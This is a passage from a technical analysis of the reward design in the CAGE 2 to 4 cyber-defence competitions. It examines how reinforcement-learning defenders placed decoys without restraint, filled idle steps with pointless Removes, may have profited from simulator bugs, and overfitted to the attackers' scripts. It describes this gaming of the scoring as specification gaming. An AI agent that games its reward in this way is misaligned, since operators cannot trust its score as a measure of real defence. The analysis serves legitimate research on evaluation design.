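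These tests are good evidence that the agents respond to the attack rather than repeating a fixed sequence of actions. They can't show whether the agents use a reasonable number of decoys, because neither test penalizes placing them. An agent could respond to every real threat and still place five times as many decoys as an operator would tolerate.

A rough calculation suggests what a price would change. Let $q$ be the chance that red attacks a given decoy, $n$ the number of steps this delays red, $v$ the points that blue saves per step of delay and $c$ the penalty for placing the decoy. Assuming blue has no better use for the step, the decoy is worth placing if

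$$q\,n\,v > c$$

For a decoy that would delay a successful B-line attack by two steps, $n\,v$ is about 26. Even with a penalty $c$ of one point, the same as for a Restore, placing it would raise blue's expected score whenever red had more than about a 4% chance of attacking it. A decoy that only delayed red's control of one user machine by two steps would save at most 0.2 points, so blue should never place it at that penalty. With $c$ at zero, both are worth placing. With a moderate penalty, blue would probably still place the decoys on the main attack route but drop many of the others.

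The CAGE 2 reward is hackable by the formal definition of Skalse and colleagues if decoys have any real downside. Adding a decoy that saves 0.05 points raises the written reward, but if the decoy's true penalty is 0.1 points, it lowers the true reward. This is a weak criticism, because almost any simplified reward would also be hackable by this definition. It also applies only to the surplus decoys, and nobody has measured how much those contributed to the leading defenders' scores.

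On this evidence, using decoys was legitimate, and placing them without restraint was a predictable response to scoring that did not penalise it. The advantage gained from attackers that keep repeating failed exploits is harder to defend, since it would disappear against a real intruder who recognised the decoys. That weakness lies in the attackers' scripts, so a penalty for placing decoys would not correct it. In CAGE 4, the organisers made decoys slower to place and gave red a way to detect them.

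## Ineffective removals and unnecessary restores in CAGE 2

When an attack gets past the decoys, blue can evict red with a Remove, which has no penalty but works only against user-level access, or with a Restore, which loses a point. The winning CAGE 2 agent, entered by team CardiffUni, spent about half its actions on Removes, almost none of which could have evicted red. When it used Restore, red usually had only user-level access, so a Remove would nominally have been enough.

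### Where the Removes went

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) compared the actions of the Cardiff agent and Mindrake's CAGE 2 entry with the true state of the machines they targeted. Removes made up 56% of the Cardiff agent's actions according to the paper's text and 44% according to the title of one chart, but the pattern is the same with either figure.

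| Red's access to the target | Share of the Cardiff agent's Removes | Can Remove work? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 84% | There is nobody to evict |
| Root | 15.3% | No |
| User-level | 0.42% | Yes |

Removes make up 56% of the agent's actions, or 56 in a 100-step episode. About 47 of these target machines with no attacker, and about 9 target machines where red already has root access. Removes aimed at user-level access make up only about 0.25% of the agent's actions, or roughly one every four episodes. For the Mindrake agent, that share was 0.12%.

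Some of the Removes on clean machines may have been sensible. Green agents set off false alarms, and because Remove carries no penalty, it is a reasonable response to an alarm that might be real. Episodes with the inactive attacker may also inflate the figure, since they have nobody to evict. But even if those episodes supplied a third of all Removes, about 76% of the rest would still have hit clean machines.

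### Why a free action fills idle steps

On a quiet network, Sleep and a pointless Remove lead to the same total reward:

$$Q(s,\text{Remove}) = Q(s,\text{Sleep})$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is blue's expected total reward if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its policy. When two actions have the same value, training doesn't favor either one, so which one the agent learns to choose can depend on the random starting values of its neural network and on chance during training.

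Blue has many such steps to fill. The Alan Turing Institute's developer guide lists 33 suitable combinations of decoy and machine, excluding User 0. A defender that placed them all would still have 67 steps left in a 100-step episode, though it might need some of those to replace decoys or evict red.

The tie may not be exact, because a speculative Remove occasionally catches an intruder that blue has missed. According to the guide, blue detects most kinds of exploit only 95% of the time, and Emerson and colleagues found a much lower detection rate on certain machines. But if 0.42% of Removes evict an intruder and each eviction saves blue one Restore, the average Remove is worth only about 0.004 points. A penalty of 0.01 points per Remove would then make Sleep the better choice, although such a small difference would be hard to learn when scores vary by several points between episodes.

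Removes could also have helped a policy with no memory of its own track which alarms it had already handled, a use that the table cannot show. After a Remove, the machine's entry in blue's observation changes to a code meaning that blue has used the action there, whether or not it worked.

The same reward can also produce agents that rarely use Remove and often use Restore. Bates and colleagues trained defenders on the standard CAGE 2 reward in a corrected and simplified version of the simulator. Over 100 steps, these agents averaged 3.34 Removes, compared with 57.36 Restores on enterprise servers. The Restores alone would lose about 57 points, so these agents were much weaker defenders than Cardiff's. Still, they show that the reward allows an agent to spend most of its time on Removes but doesn't push every agent to do so.

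Filling idle steps this way is a weak case of specification gaming, since the agent gains almost nothing from it. The reward does not account for something a network operator would care about.

### The organisers' reading of the same policy

Kiely and colleagues interpreted the winner's behaviour very differently. They describe their Agent 1, whose scores match the Cardiff agent's, as following a highly effective "analyse and remove strategy", in which it inspected machines and evicted red before red could escalate.

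Kiely and colleagues relied on the share of each type of action, which does not distinguish a Remove that evicts an intruder from one aimed at a clean machine. They acknowledge this problem when they compare Agents 1 and 5, which had a similar mix of actions. Without data on states or observations, the organisers could not conclude that the two strategies were alike.

The timing of an attack also makes their account doubtful. Red needs only one step to escalate after breaking in. If blue spends that step on Analyse, red has root access by the time blue can use Remove, and the Remove fails. Analyse followed by Remove could work only if blue happened to be analysing the machine in the same step as the break-in, or if red delayed its escalation.

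Restore therefore probably did nearly all of the evicting. The Cardiff agent lost an average of 13.76 points per 100-step episode against B-line, so it can have averaged at most about 14 Restores per episode. Restores were a small share of its actions and are easy to overlook in a chart of its action frequencies.

Claypoole and colleagues' records show that most Removes had no intruder to evict, but not why the agent chose them or how much they affected its score. Replacing every Remove with Sleep and rerunning the evaluation would test their effect directly. If the total stayed close to −54.57, the Removes had little effect on the score, but if it fell sharply, they had some use other than eviction, such as marking the observation.

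### Restores where red had only user-level access

Both defenders also seem to use Restore when Remove would be enough. Claypoole and colleagues found that 71.1% of the Cardiff agent's Restores and 65.5% of the Mindrake agent's were on machines where red had only user-level access. If Remove would have worked in all of those cases, each of those Restores lost blue a point unnecessarily.

Blue has to choose between Remove and Restore without knowing red's level of access. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* formally models a defender that sees activity on a machine but cannot see how far the intrusion has gone unless it uses Analyse. According to the Alan Turing Institute, an exploit appears in the observation with the same code whatever access it gave. In Claypoole and colleagues' data, about a quarter of successful exploits gave root access at once,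 so blue cannot assume from an alarm about a new break-in that Remove is enough.

Even if red starts with user-level access, it may soon escalate its privileges. B-line goes straight from exploiting a machine to escalating. Meander ranks scanning above both exploiting and escalating, so it has normally run out of things to scan before it breaks in. Both attackers will therefore usually escalate in the step after the exploit, which is also blue's first chance to respond.

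According to the Alan Turing Institute, when red and blue act on the same machine in the same step, the simulator gives escalation priority over Remove but gives Restore priority over escalation. If red has user-level access at the start of a step and escalates, Remove leaves red with root access, whereas Restore leaves the machine clean. Under this rule, many of the apparently unnecessary Restores were the only action that could have worked.

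The sources disagree about the order of play. Bates and colleagues also describe red as acting first, which leads to the same result. Claypoole and colleagues describe a different order. If blue acted first, a Remove could evict red before it escalated. The chance that a Remove fails could therefore range from about 25% to nearly 100%.

### When a Restore is better than a free Remove

How high that chance must be to justify a Restore depends on how much a failed Remove would lose. The comparison needs some simplifying assumptions:

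- Blue knows that red has access to a machine, but not which level, and must use either Remove or Restore on it now.
- Restore always evicts red and loses one point.
- Remove loses nothing itself and fails with probability $q$.
- If Remove fails, blue goes on to lose $F$ points, including the penalty for any later Restore. If it works, blue loses nothing.
- The machine is equally safe after either action succeeds, and blue has no better use for its steps.

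The expected loss is then 1 for Restore and $qF$ for Remove, so Restore is better if

$$q > \frac{1}{F}$$

Suppose blue checks the machine with Analyse after a failed Remove and then restores it. Red has root access at the end of two steps, so $F = 2p + 1$, where $p$ is the penalty per step for that machine. $F$ is 1.2 points for a user machine and 3 for a server.

If blue does not notice the failure, the loss can be much larger. Suppose red is on the enterprise server that leads to the operational server, and nothing else stops it. Red then escalates on the enterprise server, scans the operational server, exploits it, escalates there and uses Impact. Blue loses 1, 1, 1, 2 and 12 points over those five steps, a total of 17.

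| Machine and what follows a failed Remove | $F$ | Restore is better if Remove fails more than |
|---|---|---|
| User machine; blue checks it, then restores it | 1.2 | 83% of the time |
| User machine; red keeps it for 30 steps and spreads no further | 3 | 33% |
| Server; blue checks it, then restores it | 3 | 33% |
| Server on the path to Impact; red reaches Impact once | 17 | 6% |

If red would hold a user machine for ten steps or fewer without spreading, $F$ is at most 1, so Restore never scores higher than Remove.

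If escalation takes priority over Remove and red escalates immediately, $q$ is close to 1 and Restore beats Remove in every row. Remove would then be no better than Sleep, which would explain why a trained agent so rarely used it on a machine where red had user-level access.

If blue acts first, the choice between Remove and Restore depends on the machine. Remove would still fail against about a quarter of new break-ins. The defenders' own Restores suggest a similar or slightly higher rate, since the Cardiff agent used 29% of its Restores, and the Mindrake agent 34.5%, on machines where red did not have user-level access. If red had root access on all of those machines, Removes in their place would have failed at those rates. With $q$ between 25% and 35%, Remove is clearly better on a user machine that blue will check afterwards, and the two are nearly equal on a server that blue will check.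 Restore is far better on a server where a failure would go unnoticed until Impact.

A defender has to check separately whether a Remove worked, because the observation that follows doesn't show it and the original simulator reported every Remove as successful. A defender that doesn't follow up with Analyse is therefore closer to the situations in the second and fourth rows, where Restore is easier to justify.

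However, Restore also deletes the machine's decoys. If keeping them is worth another point to blue, the thresholds for the two cases with a follow-up check rise from 83% to 91% and from 33% to 50%.

The argument that Restores are irrational is therefore strongest for user machines, and only if blue acts before red. On servers leading to the operational server, the penalties make a Restore sensible even when a Remove would probably have worked.

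### What a real network would pay

Evicting an intruder from a real network takes more than a single penalty-free action. *Identify and Terminate Suspicious Processes*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises defenders to consider the effects of stopping a legitimate process that an attacker has hijacked. It also recommends taking a system image or saving the process's memory before terminating anything, and removing whatever would let the attacker return.

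If a defender used Remove the way the Cardiff agent did, staff would have to do this work about 47 times per 100 steps on machines with no intruder. Careless removals could also interrupt legitimate programs and destroy evidence. The CAGE 2 score doesn't include the labour or the interruptions.

Even a very small penalty for Removes would have mattered in the competition. The nine evaluation conditions add up to 540 steps. If Removes made up 44% to 56% of the Cardiff agent's actions throughout, a penalty of 0.01 points each would have lowered its total by 2.4 to 3.0 points, and its lead over third place was 2.48 points. But its rivals would also have lost points for their own Removes, and an agent trained with the penalty could have avoided most of it by sleeping instead.

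A needless Restore does more harm than a needless Remove, and the score represents that harm with a one-point penalty. CAGE Challenge's *Restore*, a tutorial for the fourth challenge, explains that the action reimages a machine and returns any files the red agent altered to their previous state. A real reimage can take a machine out of service for hours, lose recent work if the backups are old, and erase the evidence of how the attacker got in.

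Putting a price on Remove and raising the price of Restore would change the calculation. Let $c$ be the penalty for Restore and $d$ the penalty for Remove. Restore is then better if

$$q > \frac{c-d}{F}$$

Suppose a Restore on a busy server loses 5 points and a Remove loses 0.5. If blue discovers a failed Remove and restores the server after two steps, as before, $F$ is 7. Restore is then better only if Remove fails more than 64% of the time, compared with 33% under the CAGE 2 penalties.

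A real Remove might also fail more often than the simulated one, which favours Restore. The CAGE 4 documentation describes Remove as killing red's shell, the program through which red issues commands. Remove leaves root-level shells alone because the designers assume, "not realistically" in their own words, that all of them can restart. Real intruders can also set up a way to restart a shell with only user-level access, so the machine may still be compromised after a Remove that appeared to work.

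## Simulator faults and predictable attackers in CAGE 2

In CAGE 2, the simulator's code determines whether an exploit works and whether the blue defender sees it, and a script determines where the red attacker goes next. Errors in the code and predictable patterns in the scripts can therefore change which actions score well, and so what a defender learns, even though neither is part of the reward formula.

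### The catalogue of faults

In 2024 the CybORG++ project released a corrected version of CAGE 2, along with a list of faults in the original. Emerson and colleagues think these faults likely influenced defenders' strategies. The Alan Turing Institute's guide to the software describes two more oddities, both in the Remove action. The effects in the right-hand column are deductions from the game's rules, because the project did not measure them individually.

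| Fault or oddity | Probable effect on what pays |
|---|---|
| The simulator identifies the Vsftpd decoy (a fake file-transfer server) as the Apache decoy (a fake web server) | Placing both on one machine adds less protection than it should |
| Blue cannot get rid of a Femitter decoy once it is on a machine | Femitter gains an advantage over decoys that blue has to replace |
| Some exploits fail on machines where they should work | Guarding those machines is worth less |
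| Only some kinds of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised machine | Blue can ignore the other kinds for free, and restoring the machine may waste a point |
| Blue's observation often misses exploits on certain machines | Waiting for an alarm pays less there, and precautionary decoys and Removes pay more |
| Remove always reports success | Checking afterwards with Analyse looks unnecessary |
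| Remove fails if the exploited service runs under a machine's most privileged account | Restore is the only remedy on some machines |

Emerson and colleagues describe the first five as bugs that prompted the corrected release. The guide also lists the false success reports as fixed, but a defender still has to check whether each Remove worked, because the standard observation does not show this.

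According to the guide, the last oddity is probably a feature. It lists every service on Enterprise 0, the operational server and the three operational workstations as running as root. Remove would therefore fail against an intruder on any of those five machines, so using Restore there is not an overreaction.

The incomplete penalty matters most for the scoring, but it seems to have made little difference on B-line's usual route. Against a defender that does nothing, the average loss after step 50 was only about 0.02 points per step below the full penalties for everything B-line holds by then. That gap would equal about one missed server penalty every 40 steps. If the simulator often skipped penalties, it must have done so on other machines, against Meander, or before red escalated its access.

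### When both sides act on one machine

The guide also describes what happens when red and blue choose the same machine in the same step. Its text suggests that blue's action takes priority, but its table gives blue priority in only one of four cases.

| Red's action | Blue's action | Which takes priority |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Decoy | Exploit |
| Exploit | Restore | Exploit |
| Escalate | Remove | Escalate |
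| Escalate | Restore | Restore |

A decoy placed in the same step as the attack comes too late, so defenders do better to place decoys in advance. A Restore in the same step as the break-in also fails. The guide describes simultaneous action as a feature of CAGE 2, so defenders in the corrected version have the same reason to prefer Restore to Remove when red is about to escalate.

### MiniCAGE

CybORG++ also includes MiniCAGE, a simpler program written to reproduce the same game faster. It replaces the simulator's many files and processes with arrays of numbers, so one processor can run many networks at once. In Emerson and colleagues' timing tests, it ran about 15 to 950 times as fast as the original, depending on the number of iterations.

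MiniCAGE gives blue a single decoy action for each machine and automatically places the strongest decoy available. A defender trained in it therefore can't develop a preference for Femitter and doesn't waste steps learning which decoys suit which machines. The observation also records red's scans and the decoys already in place.

To check that the two programs behave alike, Emerson and colleagues ran three scripted defenders against B-line and Meander in both, with 500 episodes of 100 steps for each pairing. One defender reacted with Restore, one with decoys, and one did nothing. The two programs' mean rewards had a correlation of 1.00 and differed by no more than the standard error.

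This is good evidence that the basic mechanics match, but weaker evidence about the best learned defenders, whose totals differed by only a few points. A correlation across six pairings will be close to 1 if some defenders lose far more than others, even when each result is off by a few points. Scripted defenders are also unlikely to trigger a fault that a learning agent could find over thousands of episodes. Emerson and colleagues did not re-score the competition entries in either of their versions.

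### Whether agents exploited the faults

Heavy use of Femitter, which Kiely and colleagues found in Agents 1, 2 and 5, is the behaviour that looks most like exploitation. If a Femitter decoy survives a Restore, blue saves the step of replacing it. A learning agent could benefit from this with nothing in its observations to show that it is a bug.

But the network's layout offers a simpler explanation. In the guide's list of suitable decoys, Femitter is the only one for Enterprise 1 and Enterprise 2, and red normally goes through Enterprise 2 to reach the operational server. A defender placing a decoy on that route would have to choose Femitter whether or not it was faulty. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, the winning agent used a fixed rule to pick the most effective decoy for each machine, rather than learning which kind to use.

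Repeated placement is also hard to explain as an attempt to exploit this bug. If a decoy is permanent, blue needs to place it only once per machine, and the guide lists Femitter as suitable for just three machines that blue can defend. Agents that kept placing it were probably filling idle steps with another action that carried no penalty, much as the winner did with Remove.

Stronger evidence comes from two bugs that the organisers fixed in August 2022, the month after the submission deadline. One made an exploit fail on User 3 and User 4. The other made the first observation falsely show that red had scanned every machine. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* reports its team's results from retraining the winning agent on the fixed version. Each figure is the sum of the mean losses over 30, 50 and 100 steps.

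| Attacker | Loss in the competition version | Loss after retraining on the fixed version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 23.64 | 27.82 | 18% |
| Meander | 30.93 | 31.51 | 2% |
| Both | 54.57 | 59.34 | 9% |

The increase of 4.8 points is larger than the gap between first and sixth place in the competition, though the fixes would presumably have changed the other teams' scores too. The team also trained the agent on the old version and reports getting the old scores again, so its training set-up probably did not cause the increase.

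The winner's score therefore depended on the bugs, but the winner did not necessarily take advantage of them, because fixing them also made the game harder for blue. With the bugs fixed, the exploit works on User 3 and User 4, which gives red an easier way into half of the user machines that blue can defend.

A further run could help to separate the two explanations. Let $J_{\text{old}}$ and $J_{\text{new}}$ be the mean score on the old and fixed versions, and let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ be the agents trained on each. If the old agent moves to the fixed version without retraining, the drop in its score has two parts:

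$$J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \big[J_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{old}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}})\big] + \big[J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}})\big]$$

The first bracket is the 4.8 points that the retraining measured. The second is the points the old agent loses on the fixed version because it was trained on the old one. A value near zero would mean that the winner was probably using an ordinary defence in an easier version of the game. A large value would mean that some of its behaviors worked only while the bugs existed. The paper does not report a run of the old agent on the fixed version.

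The paper raises the possibility that some defenders exploited simulator bugs when it discusses curiosity, a training method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Curiosity had helped earlier defenders against B-line in CAGE 1 and in CAGE 2 before the deadline, but it did not help on the fixed version. One explanation in the paper is that correcting the code ruled out "unorthodox defense strategies" that had relied on bugs in CAGE 1. Another is that the winner's ready-made rule for decoys left less for curiosity to discover. The first explanation remains speculation because the paper gives no example of an unorthodox strategy.

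### How a script becomes part of the task

A defender could also profit from the attackers' habits, which were no fault in the code. Blue's training data come from the simulator and the attacker together. If $s$ is the state of the game, including red's own records, $a$ is red's action and $b$ is blue's, the chance of moving to a new state $s'$ is:

$$P(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_{a} \pi_R(a \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

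Here $\pi_R$ is the attacker's script and $T$ represents the simulator's rules. Blue observes only the result on the left, so its learning algorithm cannot distinguish a fact about networks from a pattern in the script. Blue gets the same reward for blocking a route that any intruder would need as for predicting which machine Meander will try next.

The scripts follow many such patterns. B-line never touches the three operational workstations, so a defender facing it can ignore them. Meander chooses actions in a fixed order of priority and breaks ties by taking the option that became available first. For example, if it scanned User 1 before User 2, it will attack User 1 first.

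Meander also doesn't return to machines it has lost. According to *Beyond CAGE*, it keeps a list of the machines it has exploited and will not exploit one again unless its latest attempt failed, even if blue has since evicted Meander from it. This makes Restore much more valuable than it would be against an attacker that returned. If blue restores a user machine at step 40 of a 100-step episode, Meander stays away for the rest of the episode, which saves about 6 points for a penalty of 1. If Meander came straight back, the same Restore would save only 0.2 points.

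Against B-line, anticipating the attacker helped more than having good information. The Apple team trained one defender with perfect alarms and advance knowledge of the attacker, and it lost 14.94 points over 100 steps. The team's best competition entry, which had ordinary noisy alarms, lost 11.5. The team attributes this to B-line's fixed path, which is easy to anticipate. The comparison isn't clean, because the competition entry also combined the votes of many networks. Against Meander, the defender with perfect alarms did better, losing 15.18 points while the competition entry lost 19.45.

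### The last steps of an episode

Each episode ends at a fixed step, so a late Restore on a user machine cannot save enough to repay its one-point penalty. If something else already protects the servers and blue restores the machine at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the net gain is at most:

$$0.1\,(T - t + 1) - 1$$

A repair in the last nine steps lowers blue's score, even if red would never return. The last repair that raises the score is at step 20 of a 30-step episode and step 90 of a 100-step episode. In the shorter episode, blue therefore gains nothing by removing an intruder during the final third.

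Agent 1 favoured decoys more in short episodes and Analyse and Remove more in long ones, but it was probably not reacting to the approaching end of the episode. The standard observation has four bits for each of 13 machines and no clock, so a defender that sees only this observation cannot tell step 25 of a 30-step episode from step 25 of a 100-step one.

A step counter would not have helped the defender much either. The evaluation used equal numbers of episodes of each length, so at step 25 a defender that knew the step but not the length could expect 36 more steps on average, counting the current one. Restoring a user machine would then save up to 3.6 points, well above the penalty for Restore. Leaving the machine alone becomes better only from step 92, when the episode must be 100 steps long and fewer than ten steps remain. Even then, the defender gains at most 0.9 points for each Restore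 it avoids. The end-of-episode effect is a flaw in the reward, but it is very unlikely to have decided the competition.

### Tests on altered networks and a new attacker

The network with swapped servers, which tripled Agent 2's loss, was one of three on which the Apple team reran its six CAGE 2 entries in 2022. Each defender played 500 episodes at each length, without retraining, on these altered networks:

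- **User machines swapped:** four user machines exchanged identities, which also changed their operating systems and the servers they led to.
- **Servers swapped:** two enterprise servers exchanged operating systems and services.
- **Extra routes:** all four user machines led to both of the first two enterprise servers, whereas each had originally led to only one of them.

The team also wrote a new attacker, RandomMeander, which differs from Meander only in that it attacks known machines at random, whether or not it has exploited them before. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, but it also returns to machines from which blue has evicted it. The team tested it over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

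The table gives points lost. The first four columns of figures are totals over both original attackers and all three lengths, and the last two are means over 100 steps.

| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes | Meander | RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ensembles (Agent 2) | 57.1 | 166.2 | 172.3 | 71.2 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Ensemble | 58.6 | 147.2 | 183.6 | 74.1 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
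| One network, trained on each attacker in turn | 69.9 | 131.9 | 132.4 | 87.6 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| One network, trained on varying mixtures of attackers | 72.3 | 166.2 | 172.5 | 103.5 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| One network, with tuned settings | 73.4 | 95.2 | 165.6 | 74.3 | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| Separate networks for action and target | 120.2 | 176.9 | 255.6 | 117.4 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

Two of the totals for the swapped user machines don't match the paper's detailed figures, which add up to 140.9 for Agent 2 and 137.2 for the other ensemble. By either set of figures, both defenders lost more than twice as much as on the original network. The defenders that did best in the competition had some of the largest declines.

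Swapping user machines raised Agent 2's loss over 100 steps from 11.5 to 54.5 points against B-line, but only from 19.5 to 27.6 against Meander. Meander takes over all the user machines before it moves on, so confusion about them matters less by the time it reaches the servers.

The extra routes did much less harm. Agent 2's total loss rose by about 25%, and two of the six defenders scored almost the same as before. *Beyond CAGE* argues that this case is the closest to a real deployment, because operators usually know what each machine is but may not know every path between machines. If so, the tripled losses in the other tests are larger than a real deployment would likely see, although real network inventories also contain mistakes.

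RandomMeander is a less efficient attacker than Meander. The three baseline defenders (one restores machines, one acts at random and one does nothing) all lost 10% to 24% fewer points to it than to Meander. Five of the six learned defenders did 11% to 65% worse against it. The team attributes this partly to RandomMeander returning to machines it has lost, which the defenders had never encountered in an attacker. The sixth, which has separate networks for action and target, did 27% better, though it had been by far the weakest against Meander.

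The extra losses were modest in absolute terms. Agent 2 lost about 7 more points per episode than before, for a total of 26.8, compared with 175.2 for the baseline that restores machines. Most of what the defenders had learned carried over to RandomMeander, but part of their advantage over Meander did not.

### A later test with slower attackers

Three years later, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) reported a much larger failure. In its test, B-line and Meander had a 50% chance of doing nothing at each turn but otherwise kept their strategies. The winning CAGE 2 agent, without retraining, scored up to 1,982% worse, even though slower attackers should be easier to defend against. If that percentage is relative to the agent's usual loss of 16.6 points over 100 steps against Meander, it lost about 346 points.

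The agent had mistaken the slowed Meander for B-line, so it used the wrong one of its two specialist policies. Its high competition score had depended partly on recognising an attacker by its behaviour, and a change of pace was enough to make that recognition fail. King and colleagues' own defender scored about the same as before against the slowed Meander and lost about half as much as usual to the slowed B-line.

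That defender, which King and colleagues built in several versions, represents the network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines between them. The version that coped with the unfamiliar attacker in the slow-attacker test still expected the machines in a fixed order. When the team shuffled the whole order, its loss rose to 1,950.72 points, barely better than the 1,999.41 for acting at random.

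Two other versions apply the same learned rule to every machine, whatever its position in the list. Shuffling the list changed their scores by less than 2%, and they could defend networks with a machine added or removed. They had more difficulty when the team added eight user machines, nearly doubling the number of targets.

Hand-written rules can limit a defender to one network, just as learned habits do. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024) observes that one high-scoring CAGE 2 agent could not handle new configurations unless someone updated its scenario-specific rules by hand.

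Avoiding this dependence did not improve an entrant's score, because the evaluation never changed the network or the attackers' scripts. On the original network and attackers, King and colleagues' two more flexible versions lost 60.14 and 62.08 points, compared with the winner's 54.57. Both would have finished behind sixth place in 2022.

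## Penalties for disrupted users in CAGE 3 and 4

In CAGE 1 and 2, the one-point penalty for a Restore represented all the disruption blue caused. CAGE 3 and 4 instead simulate people who send messages or work on their machines, and blue loses points when they fail to do so. Blue therefore loses more points for a repair or traffic block that interrupts more work. The later challenges also dropped the penalty for each step that red controls a machine, so an intruder who disturbs nobody does not affect the score.

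### Message delivery in CAGE 3

In CAGE 3, a green agent on each of the 18 drones sends one message per step to a randomly chosen drone. Blue loses one point for each message that fails. Hicks and colleagues list four ways this can happen: a drone on the route blocks the message, red intercepts it, a drone on the route runs out of bandwidth, or no chain of drones within radio range connects the sender to the recipient. An episode of 500 steps contains 9,000 messages, so the worst possible score is −9,000.

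If red takes over all 18 drones, blue loses 18 points for every remaining step, the same as if every later message had failed. (Hicks and colleagues print this term with its sign reversed, but their minimum of −9,000 fits this reading.) If the episode ended when red won instead, blue could limit its losses by losing early. A defender that gave up all its drones by step 80 would lose at most 1,440 points, a better score than any defender in the paper achieved.

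Blue loses points for blocking or retaking a drone only if the action makes messages fail. Each drone has 100 units of bandwidth per step. A retake uses 10 units on every drone along its route, and a message uses one. Even if all 18 messages passed through the same drone, it would have room for eight retakes in that step. An occasional retake therefore loses Blue no points, but many at once could overload the busiest drones.

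A block can lead to a larger penalty. It drops all traffic from the blocking drone to its target, including legitimate messages, until a blue agent lifts it or the episode ends. If every neighbour blocks an infected drone, blue loses about two points per step, one for the message that the drone's user sends and, on average, one for a message addressed to the drone. Messages that would have passed through the drone may fail too. If those blocks stayed in place for 400 steps, blue would lose about 800 points.

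### Why hand-written rules did best in CAGE 3

Hicks and colleagues ran each of the following defences for 1,000 episodes.

| Defence | Mean points lost |
|---|---|
| None needed: malware switched off | 355.3 |
| 7 Canary agents and 11 learned agents | 1,487.9 |
| Canary on every drone | 1,577.7 |
| PPO, with messages between blue agents | 6,745.3 |
| Every drone always clears low-privilege malware from itself | 7,396.8 |
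| PPO | 7,617.8 |
| No action | 8,292.1 |
| Every drone always retakes a random drone | 8,309.7 |

About 4% of messages fail even without malware, because the drones drift out of range of one another. Blue cannot prevent those losses.

Under Canary, the team's hand-written defender, each healthy drone broadcasts its identity at every step. When malware takes over a drone, it replaces the blue agent there and the broadcasts stop. Neighbouring drones detect this, warn the rest of the swarm and try to repair the drone, usually by blocking it, retaking it and then lifting the block. This keeps blocks short, which suits a reward that deducts points for every undelivered message.

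The standard PPO agents could not have learned this strategy because they observe only the current step and cannot tell when a neighbour has stopped broadcasting. When Hicks and colleagues added a record of which neighbours needed repair to the agents' observations, their loss fell from 7,617.8 to 6,884.4 points. That is still more than four times Canary's loss, so the lack of memory was only part of the problem. The eighteen agents also learn at the same time, so each keeps changing the conditions the others are learning from, whereas the Canary agents follow one protocol from the start.

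The mixed team in the table shows that learned agents could contribute once they had competent partners. Hicks and colleagues gradually introduced them into a swarm of Canary agents, and also changed their observations and training reward. According to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, the best entries in the competition itself all used hand-written rules.

Clearing malware from one's own drone carries no penalty, and Canary does it in just over 80% of its actions. About half of the CAGE 2 winner's actions were Removes, which also carried no penalty, but frequent clearing is better justified for Canary because low-privilege malware on a drone always escalates at the next step and half of all break-ins raise no alarm. Clearing as a precaution is therefore sensible when no neighbour needs help.

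### The CAGE 4 penalty tables

CAGE 4 applies the same approach to a military base and adds a timetable. The network contains a headquarters and two deployed networks, A and B, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone. A contractor network controls the drones and connects to the base over the internet. Red starts in the contractor network, which no blue agent defends, and always keeps a foothold there.

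Each episode has three phases. Phase 1 is for planning, and every zone has low priority. In phase 2A, the mission in deployed network A is active and that network's zones have high priority. In phase 2B, the same is true of deployed network B. The table below combines TTCP's separate penalty tables for each phase and lists the points lost per event in the order phase 1 / phase 2A / phase 2B.

| Zone | Failed local work | Failed access to a service | Red Impact |
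|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 10 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 10 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 10 |
| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

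Penalties change the most in the operational zones, where a failed piece of work or an Impact loses one point during planning and ten during the zone's own mission.

### When a user's failure loses points

At each step, a green agent does local work, tries to reach a service or sleeps. Local work fails if the machine is unavailable, for example because blue is restoring it. Red can also make local work fail more often with DegradeServices, which needs root access. An attempt to reach a service fails if the agent cannot connect. Blue loses the same number of points whether red or blue caused the failure.

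Green agents only attempt connections that the communication policy allows in the current phase, so a block that follows the policy doesn't interrupt them. During mission A, for instance, the policy cuts off Operational Zone A from every other zone and lets Restricted Zone A connect only to headquarters.

King and colleagues explain that when a user in one zone fails to reach a server in another, the size of the penalty depends on the current phase and the server's subnet. TTCP's tables do not specify this.

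The original heading for the Impact penalties is "Red impact/access". "Access" probably refers to another penalty TTCP lists, for users who access a compromised service. Blue loses no points merely because red has root access to a machine. If red copied every file on a headquarters server and left its users alone, blue would lose nothing. In CAGE 2, by contrast, blue lost a point for each step that red had root access on a server, even if red did nothing with it.

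This omission matters little against the official attacker, which aims to disrupt users. TTCP's *Red Overview* describes the red agents' purpose as interfering with green actions, and none of their ten actions steals data. But the reward gives a defender trained on it no incentive to detect an attacker that steals data without disrupting users.

### The zeros and an asymmetry

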